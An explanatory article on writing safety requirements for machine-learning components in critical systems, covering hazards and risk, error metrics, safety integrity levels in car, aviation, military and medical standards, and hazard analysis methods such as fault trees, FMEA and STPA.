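# Specifying safety requirements for machine-learning components in critical systems

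## Harm, requirements and machine-learning components

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or malfunction can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, car brakes, radiation therapy machines and railway signals. Engineers write safety requirements, which are checkable statements of what such a system and its parts must do, or how rarely they may fail. For a long time, these parts were mechanical, electrical or programmed by hand. Some now use machine learning (ML), in which an algorithm fits a mathematical function to many examples instead of a programmer writing the rules. The US National Academies' expert committee report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) found that the people who build ML and the people who engineer safety have different methods, standards and cultures. Writing a safety requirement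 for an ML component requires combining knowledge from both fields.

### Harm and risk in one everyday system

Many new cars can brake by themselves when a pedestrian steps into their path. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents SMIRK, a research demonstrator of such a system that runs only in a driving simulator. Its radar detects objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. If that time is less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, SMIRK brakes at full power.

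ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury or damage to the health of people, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard broadly, as a potential source of harm. For a particular system, a more useful definition is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. SMIRK's developers identified two such hazards. In the first, the car fails to brake for a pedestrian it is about to hit. In the second, which they call ghost braking, the car brakes hard when it should not, for instance because the network has mistaken a traffic cone for a person. Neither state is harm in itself, since the driver may brake in time in the first case and no car may be following in the second.

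Severity is how bad the harm would be, usually given as a class. The developers rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high and that of ghost braking as high, because both can kill. They also judged whether the driver could prevent the harm. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK has missed, but has almost no chance to counteract a sudden full stop caused by ghost braking.

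Exposure is how often, or for what share of operating time, the system is in a situation where a failure could cause harm. For example, a camera that fails to detect pedestrians causes no harm on a road without any. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and ISO/IEC treats that probability as depending on exposure, the hazardous event and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. As an invented example, suppose a car meets a pedestrian on a collision course once in 10,000 hours of driving, the system misses 7 in 100 of these pedestrians, and the driver then fails to brake one time in ten. The probability of a collision per hour of driving is 0.0001 × 0.07 × 0.1, or about one in 1.4 million. This calculation assumes that the driver's lapses are independent of the system's misses, but fog could easily cause both.

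Whether one in 1.4 million hours is acceptable depends on what risk is tolerable. ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as risk accepted in a given context, based on society's current values. The National Academies committee notes that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military use. Industry standards also use severity to assign an assurance level, which determines how rigorous development must be.

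A safety goal names a hazard that the whole system must avoid. SMIRK's developers covered two hazards in one sentence, which requires emergency braking "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" rules out failing to brake for a pedestrian, and the "only if" rules out ghost braking, where the vehicle brakes although no such collision is imminent.

### What makes a requirement checkable

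"The car shall detect pedestrians reliably" is a poor requirement, because two engineers could test the same car, disagree about whether it complies, and have no way to settle the matter. A checkable version names a metric, a threshold, the conditions and a confidence level. One of SMIRK's requirements supplies the first two and part of the third. With the remaining conditions and a confidence level added, it would read:

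> In clear daylight on a rural road, at up to 70 km/h, the pedestrian recognition component shall miss no more than 7% of pedestrians who are within 50 m and less than four seconds from collision. Testing shall establish this with 95% confidence.

The confidence level is needed because a test covers only a sample of pedestrians. A component with a true miss rate of 8% breaks the requirement, but in a test on 100 independently chosen pedestrians it would still miss five or fewer about 18% of the time. A team that looked only at the score would then pass it.

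In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) make a requirement more precise in the same way. They start with a component that must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing "in their correct position" when the car is 50 metres away. They then define "correct position" as within 5 pixels of the true position, and "identify" as an accuracy of at least 0.93. They also add robustness requirements, under which the component must maintain this performance across a range of conditions, such as changes in lighting or a person's pose.

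*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents a template for requirements that includes the context, the metric, the acceptance criterion, the number of inputs over which to judge it, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence. Older ways of writing requirements have no place for most of these details. The paper's conventional example requires a lane detector to pass the positions it has found to the tracking software whenever the road markings are visible. A detector that is usually wrong could satisfy that requirement.

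### Model, component and system

SMIRK's 7% limit applies to its pedestrian recognition component, an ML component made up of two ML models and the ordinary code around them. An ML model is a trained function that maps inputs to outputs. One of SMIRK's models detects pedestrians in camera images, and the other, an anomaly detector, flags images unlike the training data. The surrounding code passes images to the models, combines their outputs and rejects implausible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The full system also includes the radar, camera and brakes, and a driver may step in.

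Error rates differ between the model, the component and the system. If the detector finds a pedestrian but the anomaly detector then rejects the image as unfamiliar, the component has missed a person even though the first model was right. A component can also fail by responding too slowly, which is why Hawkins and colleagues count the computing platform as part of it. However, a system can often tolerate a model's mistake, because the next camera image arrives a tenth of a second later.

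Developers train a pedestrian detector on images with the position of each pedestrian marked. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, often millions of numbers, to reduce a score of its errors on those images. Developers then use test data, which the algorithm has not seen, to check whether the model has learned something general or has only fitted its training examples. Hawkins and colleagues ask for three separate sets: development data, internal test data for the developers' own checks, and verification data for the final check. The verification data also need to be kept from the developers, because a team that keeps testing against the same images will end up tuning the model to them. SMIRK's developers followed this split. They generated 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with other objects, and kept the verification data for an independent test before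 release.

All these data should represent the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, includes geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic among those conditions. SMIRK's domain is deliberately small: a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, clear weather with the sun overhead, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, moving at less than 15 km/h. Results from inside the domain don't show how the component would perform outside it, for example in snow or with a second pedestrian.

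### Counting errors

Suppose a team tests a detector on 1,000 images, of which 100 show a pedestrian. The counts below are invented.

| | Pedestrian in the image | No pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports a pedestrian | 93 correct detections | 9 false alarms |
| Model reports nothing | 7 misses | 891 correct rejections |

A miss, or false negative, is a pedestrian whom the model does not report. A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of a pedestrian who is not there. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the model detects (93 of 100, or 93%), and the miss rate is the remaining 7%. Precision is the share of reports that are correct (93 of 102, or about 91%). Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct (984 of 1,000, or 98.4%).

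Accuracy is the most familiar of these figures and often the least useful for safety. A model that never reported a pedestrian would still have 90% accuracy on the same images. Precision depends on how common pedestrians are. If only one image in 1,000 had one, the same model with the same recall and the same 1% rate of false alarms on empty images would have a precision of about 9%. A test set with many pedestrians therefore makes ghost braking look rarer than it will be on an empty country road.

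For a detector that draws boxes around objects, true negatives have no natural count, because an image contains endless places where no pedestrian stands. SMIRK's developers therefore limited false positives per image to 0.1%. They needed this limit as well as the one on misses because a team can usually reduce misses by accepting detections with lower confidence, which produces more false positives. Errors of the same kind can also differ in how dangerous they are. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than misreading it as 70 mph.

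### Why learned behaviour resists specification

In a conventional system, each component has a written functional specification that a reviewer can compare with the code. In contrast, the National Academies committee writes that "the specification for each learning component is a set of training examples". This set is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible camera image, let alone every combination of camera image and laser scan. Between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that responses vary smoothly, so that an input between two known ones gets a response between theirs. The committee considers this inherently difficult for some ML algorithms.

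The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), described the same difficulty in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities. It observed that engineers may be unable to describe such behaviour fully by the usual method of passing requirements down from the system to its parts, and that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, conclude from a survey of the literature that full specification is impractical, partly because concepts such as "pedestrian" have no exact definition. They favour partial specification, with monitoring in operation to cover what it leaves out. Hawkins and colleagues grant that leaving requirements implicit in the data is part of ML's appeal. Leaving them implicit works worst for rare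 events such as accidents.

Errors are also normal in a learned component. When a conventional part fails, engineers look for a broken wire or a mistake in the code, but a neural network can miss a pedestrian without either fault. Training rarely eliminates errors on the training images, and even if it did, the network could still make errors on new ones. The National Academies committee lists several causes: ambiguous images in poor light or bad weather, gaps in the training data, wrong labels, and a tendency to do better on common cases than on rare ones. Models also learn accidental patterns in the data. For example, one model that distinguished bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

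The National Academies committee compared the accuracy of image classifiers with what safety engineers expect. The best classifier it cites was right on 97.0% of images in ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system with an algorithmic component is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts errors per image, whereas safety engineers often state their limits per hour of operation. A camera that delivers 10 images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a 3% error rate would mean 1,080 wrong answers an hour, most of them harmless. The gap is still enormous, and the committee concluded that existing ML methods could not close it alone. Its figures date from the end of 2024, and better classifiers narrow the gap without making the specification complete. The committee proposes designing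 systems that stay safe when the component is wrong, for instance by adding radar that still works when the camera fails.

The committee also wants components to maintain a verified level of accuracy across all their operating conditions, because an average can hide poor accuracy in some of them. Suppose 90 of the 100 pedestrians in the table appeared in full daylight and 10 at dusk. If one of the seven misses occurred in daylight and six at dusk, recall would be 99% in daylight and 40% at dusk, but still 93% overall.

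Once a model's parameters are fixed after training, it normally gives the same output for exactly the same input. It therefore misses particular images and would miss them again on every repetition. The probability of a miss depends on how often such images turn up in the world, so the 7% miss rate does not mean that each pedestrian has a 7% chance of being overlooked. Shahbeigi and colleagues call such failures systematic and assign them a probability of 1 until someone removes the cause.

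Repeated chances to detect a pedestrian add less safety when misses are correlated. If misses in successive images were independent, a detector with a 7% miss rate would overlook a pedestrian in five consecutive images less than twice in a million attempts. But five images taken within half a second are nearly identical, so the true figure could be close to 7%. SMIRK has a separate requirement for such sequences: in 99% of them, the component may miss a pedestrian in at most one of the five images.

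### From hazard to evidence

Specifying an ML component means working down from possible harm to test results. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the short example of a component that recognises stop signs for a self-driving car.

1. Hazard. Engineers identify the states that can lead to harm. Here, the car drives on past a stop sign that it has not registered.
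2. Probability and severity. They estimate how often the car will meet a stop sign, how likely a miss is to end in a collision, and how bad the collision would be.
3. Failure budget. They set the highest failure rate they will allow, in this case a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing by the number of signs the car should meet in that distance gives a permissible probability of missing any one sign.
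4. Component requirement. The camera captures each sign many times, so the system's architect works out how many detections the car needs before it acts, and from the braking distance how early it needs them. Hawkins arrives at correct detection in 95% of the frames in which a stop sign on the car's path is within 80 metres.
5. Model threshold. Developers translate the component requirement into figures they can measure on test data, such as a minimum recall, together with a limit on false alarms.
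6. Evidence. Testers measure the model and then the whole component. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

Hawkins doesn't give a number for the permissible misses in step 3, so the 95% illustrates the form of the derivation, and readers can't check its arithmetic. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, examines the same link between a top-down safety assessment and a model's performance metrics for aircraft. In practice, teams also return to earlier steps. When verification shows that a model fails to meet its threshold under some conditions, Hawkins and colleagues have them revisit the data or the training, and sometimes the requirement itself.

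## How established safety standards grade harm and set requirements

Safety standards use a judgement about harm to limit how often a part may fail and to set the level of rigour required in its development. The National Academies committee distinguishes general standards, which apply to a technology in any industry, from standards for a single sector. The main general standard for electronic and programmable systems is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission.

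### Safety integrity levels in IEC 61508

*Functional safety and IEC 61508* (IEC, 2004), a basic guide, uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. A hazard analysis determines what the protection must do. In this case, when someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. IEC calls this the safety function. A risk assessment then determines how dependable the protection must be, which IEC calls safety integrity. The required integrity depends on how bad the injury could be, from a bruise to an amputated hand, and on how often people lift the cover. In the example, the protection must meet safety integrity level (SIL) 2 on a scale from 1 to 4.

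Each level corresponds to a range of failure probabilities.

| Level | Probability of failing to act when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column applies to protection that must act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant. The right-hand column applies to functions that act more often or continuously. If workers clean the blade every day, SIL 2 allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours for the switch, circuit, motor and brake combined. The level also affects how rigorously developers must meet the standard's other requirements, as Omron, a maker of industrial controls, notes in its customer guidance.

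The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on its replacement, the third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC had not published it as of early December. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition clarifies the standard's scope for AI. It also separates two ideas that engineers often merge, the SIL that a safety function needs and the "systematic capability" of a part, which grades how well the part's development guards against systematic failures.

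### ASILs in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) adapts this approach to cars. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard's three scales. Severity runs from S1 (light and moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Exposure runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability). Controllability runs from C1, where people can easily prevent the harm, to C3, where they can hardly do so, if at all. Together, the three ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or QM ("quality management"), which means ordinary quality control is enough. Each cell below lists the results for C1, C2 and C3 in that order.

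| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A |
| E2 | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B |
| E3 | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B | A, B, C |
| E4 | QM, A, B | A, B, C | B, C, D |

The table is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. One step of exposure or controllability therefore counts as much as one step of severity. The standard's targets for random hardware failures that would violate a safety goal are below 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ per hour at ASIL B and C. For software, the ASIL determines only the development and testing methods.

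A component graded QM can still cause harm. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a camera system can work as designed and still misjudge a scene. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such shortcomings and does not exclude a hazard for low exposure alone. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads, and rated its unintended activation as QM. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard, with severity S2 and controllability C2, still needed an assessment of the remaining risk because a perception model could mistake an unsuitable road for a suitable one.

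### Severity and probability in civil aviation

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US regulator, the FAA, explains how to comply with section 25.1309 of the US aviation regulations, which covers the systems of large aeroplanes. For each severity of failure condition, it lists the highest average probability allowed per flight hour. The last column below gives the corresponding assurance level in DO-178C, the industry's guidance for aircraft software. In aviation, these are called development (or design) assurance levels (DALs).

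| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly lower safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

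The limit of 10⁻⁹ comes from accident statistics, according to *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the helicopter magazine *Vertical*. In the 1970s, aircraft had about four accidents per million flight hours, and engineers attributed about a tenth of them to aircraft systems. The target for all systems together became one accident per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Dividing that among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

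ARP4761A, an industry document from December 2023, describes how to analyse whether a design meets these limits. One of its methods is the fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure condition down to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Even if a design meets the numerical limit, the FAA doesn't allow any catastrophic condition that a single failure could cause. When a failure condition arises only in certain phases of flight, the design has to meet the limit in those phases, so a manufacturer can't average the risk of a landing aid over ten hours of cruising.

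### One hazard under two schemes

In the earlier example of the car that fails to brake for a pedestrian, ISO 26262 puts a collision at up to 70 km/h in severity class S3. If a car meets a pedestrian on a collision course once in 10,000 hours of driving, exposure is E1, the class for situations that most drivers meet less than once a year. The driver can normally still brake, so controllability is C2. The three class numbers add up to 6, so the hazard is rated QM, which carries no ASIL and no target failure rate.

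By aviation's criteria, the death of one pedestrian would make the same failure hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Exposure affects the calculated probability but not the severity class. With one such encounter in 10,000 hours and a 7% miss rate, the failure would occur 7 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, or 70 times the limit. Assuming that drivers fail to brake one time in ten would reduce the rate to seven times the limit, but the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. Engineers can instead argue for a lower severity class if the crew would recognise the failure and correct it in time. That argument is weak here because a detector that misses a pedestrian gives no sign that it has failed.

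The schemes can also rank hazards differently. Ghost braking on a busy road might rate S2, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL C. Hitting a pedestrian is more severe but is graded only QM. Under aviation's table, the less severe hazard would never rank higher. ISO 26262 grades also depend on who is driving. If nobody is ready to brake, controllability for the missed pedestrian becomes C3 and the grade rises from QM to ASIL A, even though the detector is unchanged. An assurance level or error limit from one industry, or even one type of vehicle, is therefore a poor starting point for another unless engineers repeat the analysis behind it.

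### Military systems and medical devices

MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's system safety standard from 2012, combines severity and probability in a matrix.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
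| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The higher the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. The standard treats software separately, on the grounds that the failure probability of a single software function is very hard to determine and can't be derived from historical data. Engineers instead grade how much control the software has, which leads to an index from 1 (most critical) to 5.

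| Software control category | Role of the software | Index if the harm could be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no chance for anyone or anything else to intervene | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls it, but independent safeguards have time to intervene | 1 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that other, independent safeguards back up | 2 |
| Influential | Provides information, but avoiding an accident doesn't depend on the operator acting on it | 3 |
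| No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and provides no safety information | 5 |

Index 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing. Index 3 does not require analysis of the design or code. A component's grade depends partly on how much authority it has. This suits ML in one respect, because a team can move a component to a less demanding grade by adding an independent safeguard, without changing the model.

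For medical devices, ISO 14971 defines a process for managing risk but does not set a universal risk matrix. The manufacturer decides which risks are acceptable and must justify its criteria. Guidance on the standard splits the probability of harm into the probability that a hazardous situation arises and the probability that it then leads to harm. For an infusion pump, these could be the probability of an overdose and the probability that the overdose injures the patient. Engineers can often estimate the second from clinical data, but the first is hard to estimate when the cause is a software fault.

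### Why hardware gets a number and software gets a process

Relays and sensors wear out or break at different times, so engineers can record how often they fail and combine the rates in a fault tree. If each of two independent sensors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 100 million. Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are mistakes in the specification, design or code that are present from the start and cause a failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. Every copy has the same faults, so running two copies gives no protection against them.

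The FAA's definitions follow this distinction. They call a mistake in requirements or design an "error", which can cause a failure but is not itself one. Because nobody can test every state of a complex system, the FAA accepts planned work to find and correct errors in place of exhaustive testing, with more rigour where the possible effects are more severe. Pai notes that fault trees that follow ARP4761A therefore leave out errors in conventional software.

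DO-178C applies the same rule. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard as stating that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". DO-178C also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from features of development, such as how quickly testers find defects, because the methods available at the time did not produce trustworthy results.

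IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, requires manufacturers to assume when they classify software that it will fail, with a probability of 1. Under the 2015 amendment, the class then depends on the possible harm and on safeguards outside the software. If a software failure in an infusion pump could cause a fatal overdose, the software belongs in class C, the strictest. If a separate mechanical limiter reduces the risk to an acceptable level, the same software belongs in class A. Software belongs in class B if the remaining risk is unacceptable but the possible injury is not serious. Assuming failure is cautious, but it means that making failures rarer does not lower the class, so a model that misses 1% of cases gets the same class as one that misses 20%.

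It remains unclear how the objectives that software developers must meet relate to the failure probabilities required at each level. Rushby calls this relation a conundrum in *High-Assurance SW*, a set of lecture slides. The slides give the number of objectives under DO-178B, the previous edition, as 28 at level D, 57 at C, 65 at B and 66 at A. Failure conditions at level A must be 100 times rarer than those at level B, yet level A adds only one objective and more independent checking.

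### The dispute over software failure probability

Software can have a probability of failure even though a program in the same state always responds to the same input in the same way. Some engineers disagree, because a given input either triggers a fault or doesn't. Littlewood and Strigini (2014) provide the basis for a reply, which is that failure concerns software in execution and a probability of failure concerns repeated executions. Nobody knows whether, in the next hour, the program's environment will supply an input that triggers a fault.

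That answers the objection of principle, but measuring the failure rate is harder. In *Explaining Certification*, Rushby estimates that random testing can establish a failure probability of about 10⁻³, or perhaps 10⁻⁴. The slides cite a calculation by Ricky Butler and George Finelli that establishing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take a billion hours of testing, or 114,000 years. Even the Airbus A320 family's record of about 10⁸ hours without a catastrophic software failure is too short. If failures arrive at a constant rate, that record shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 30 times the limit.

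Ladkin (2005) summarises a related 1993 result by Littlewood and Strigini. Anyone who wants to conclude from practical testing that software fails less than once in a million hours must already have that level of confidence before the tests begin, however well the tests are designed.

Nuclear engineers have been more willing to use numbers. Rushby gives a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand as the limit for a reactor shutdown system, which is more or less feasible to verify by testing. In a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues estimate software failure probabilities with a Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities influence one another. Their network links development quality to the number of remaining defects, and that number to the probability of failure. DO-178C omits guidance on this kind of prediction.

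Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, reviews Littlewood's proposal for connecting development rigour to failure probability. It starts from the possibility that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in its intended use. Since a perfect program contributes no failures,

> P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect).

Suppose rigorous development leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance that a program is imperfect, and an imperfect program would fail on 1 in 10,000 demands. The probability of failure on a demand is then 10⁻⁷, well below what testing alone could show. Rushby, in *Aircraft Software Certification*, interprets the first probability as the share of imperfect programs among all those that comparable processes might have produced for the same problem. This explains how reviews that find no faults can still support a claim about failures. But nobody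 can observe all those programs, so the 1 in 1,000 is a judgement.

The proposal does not help with most ML components. Developers who have measured a 7% miss rate know that the model is imperfect, so the first factor is 1 and the failure probability is how often the model errs in use.

### Pai's case for giving an ML component a failure probability

Pai makes that frequency the basis for including ML components in aviation's numerical safety assessment. Because a fixed model repeats its errors on the same inputs, how often it fails depends on the distribution of inputs, meaning how often each one occurs. Adding up the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong gives its probability of failure:

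> P(failure) = Σ 1(x) × P(x),

where the sum covers every possible input x, P(x) is the probability of that input, and 1(x) equals 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. This is the share of wrong answers that the model would give over an endless run of inputs from the distribution. For example, suppose a sign detector fails only when the sun is low behind the sign, and 2% of the images at one airport show this. Its failure probability there is 2%. At an airport where 6% of the images do, the same detector has a failure probability of 6%.

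The formula would apply equally to a conventional program with a known fault, and it can be used to answer the determinism objection in the same way as Littlewood and Strigini's account of repeated executions. In practice, learned components make errors often enough to measure how frequently they occur, whereas engineers try to remove every known dangerous fault from conventional software, which leaves failures too rare to measure.

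Pai therefore adds the component's insufficient performance to a fault tree as an event with its own probability, and acknowledges that this departs from conventional practice. The component would still have an assurance level, since a failure budget doesn't replace careful development, and Pai expects aviation authorities to require both the level and the budget. The example is an alert that warns pilots of restricted areas at an airport. Its failure condition is minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The argument is easiest to apply to limits this loose, because a valid definition of failure probability doesn't make 10⁻⁹ easier to demonstrate.

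The argument depends on the model staying fixed, because further learning would change which inputs it gets wrong. It also depends on the distribution of inputs staying stable over the period that the failure budget covers. A new design of runway sign or a move to a foggier airport could raise the failure probability without any fault in the component. Pai proposes carefully describing the operational design domain, including abnormal and extreme inputs, and using a system that keeps inputs outside that domain from reaching the model. Since nobody knows the true distribution exactly, engineers have to estimate the failure probability from test data that represent actual use.

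The formula also counts every wrong answer equally and, like any average, can hide poor performance in some conditions. One solution, based on the FAA's rule for failures in particular phases of flight, is to set the limit separately for the conditions in which a failure matters.

Pai's calculation for a sequence of images assumes that misses are independent, which isn't necessary when calculating the failure probability for one randomly chosen image. Pai concedes that successive images are not independent, and defends the assumption for setting requirements but not for verifying them, so testers need real sequences.

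## Finding the ways an ML component can cause harm

Engineers use hazard analysis to find which of a model's errors can injure someone and under what conditions, which the overall error rate does not show. They then write requirements to prevent or limit those errors. They often combine several hazard analysis methods because each has a different starting point: the system's functions, a possible accident, the system's parts, or the commands that control it.

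### Starting from the system's functions

Aircraft developers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list the system's functions and work out what would happen in each phase of flight if each function stopped, worked only partly or gave wrong output. This produces a list of failure conditions, each with a severity class and a corresponding probability limit. The method needs little change for ML, since a warning to pilots serves the same purpose whether a neural network or a conventional program generates it. However, an ML component is more likely to give a plausible wrong answer than to stop working, so engineers should assess undetected misleading output separately from missing output.

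The equivalent for cars under ISO 26262 is a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers combine each malfunction with many driving situations and rate the severity, exposure and controllability of each combination. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 such cases from industrial projects, all involving a car that produces drive force nobody requested. The cases differ in the manoeuvre, road layout, weather, visibility, speeds and position of other road users. The situation matters just as much for ML errors. Shahbeigi and Hawkins point out that missing a speed limit sign is less dangerous on an empty highway than on a busy one.

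### Tracing causes and effects

A fault tree works back from a single hazard or accident to its causes, showing which events can cause it alone and which must occur together. Aircraft engineers use fault trees to check designs against probability limits. The lowest events in a conventional tree are often part failures, but for an ML component they may be conditions such as fog, in which nothing has broken.

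Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, built a tree of this kind for a self-parking car. They linked failures to detect an object to rain, fog, snow, lighting, the angle of the sun and the car's speed, and made each condition measurable. For example, they divided fog into five bands, from visibility of at least 1,610 metres to less than 60 metres. A learning algorithm then used simulation results to refine the boundaries of the operational design domain.

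These boundaries can go directly into requirements once someone has reviewed them. The review is needed because two of the published rules can apply at once at 60 km/h in light rain and give opposite results on whether the car is inside the domain.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system or the steps of a process. Engineers identify how each could fail, what the effects would be, what could cause the failure and how anyone would notice it. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied the method to software that generates images from text, scoring each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A higher occurrence score means the failure is more likely, and a higher detection score means it is harder to notice. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number, which helps a team decide what to fix first.

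FMEA can easily treat an ML model as one more step in the process, but its usual scales may be too coarse. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), the occurrence scale runs from failures below 0.01% to "inevitable" failures above 5%. Detectors that miss 7% and 40% of pedestrians would both get the highest occurrence score. Such a scale can show that the ML component needs attention, but not whether a new version is better.

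### Analysing control actions with STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is based on the idea that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, summarise its four steps. Engineers define the losses and hazards to avoid, draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, identify unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause them. A control action can be unsafe in four ways. For an automatic braking system like SMIRK, these could be:

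- **Missing:** the car does not brake for a pedestrian it is about to hit.
- **Given when it should not be:** the car brakes hard for a traffic cone.
- **Too early, too late or out of order:** the car starts to brake when it can no longer stop in time.
- **Too long or too short:** the car releases the brakes because the detector loses the pedestrian for a few images.

Each unsafe action leads to a requirement. The last one might require the car to keep braking until the detector has found the road clear for a stated time. A team that looked only at recall could easily miss this requirement. But the analysis takes a lot of work. By Raeisdanaei and colleagues' count, a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that explain them.

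STPA is harder to apply when one network does the whole job, since the diagram then has no separate parts to examine. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted the method for a simulated delivery drone whose network had learned to fly by trial and error. They divided the mission into three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. In each phase, analysts look for actions that are too strong or weak, mistimed, missing or wrong for the context. They then add disturbances such as sensor noise, wind of up to 40 mph and obstructions that hide up to half the field of view. They use the results to limit the conditions in which the drone may fly and to change its training. The method can find dangerous behaviour, but Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot formally guarantee that none remains.

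The analysis can also include the people who build the model. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) treats data scientists' changes to a model as a control action, so analysts also consider updates that are wrong, late or missing. The scope of the analysis greatly affects its results. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes separate analyses of image generators at three points in the development pipeline, one of which covered how a model works alongside other ML models in a product.

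### Failure modes of an ML component

Whatever the method, engineers need a list of the ways the component's output can be wrong. The table uses a pedestrian detector as an example.

| Failure mode | Example | What a requirement can limit |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | It does not report a person in the road | Miss rate at a stated distance and in stated lighting |
| False alarm | It reports a shadow as a person | False alarms per image or per hour |
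| Wrong class | It reports a person as a vehicle | The rate of confusions that would change how the car responds |
| Wrong position | It places a person in the road on the pavement | Position error at the distance where the car must act |
| Error that lasts | It misses the same person in many successive images | The longest permitted run of errors |
| Misplaced confidence | It reports a wrong answer with high confidence, so no safeguard steps in | The gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy |
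| Input outside the operational design domain | It gives a normal-looking answer in snow, which was absent from its training data | The share of such inputs that a monitor must catch, and how quickly |

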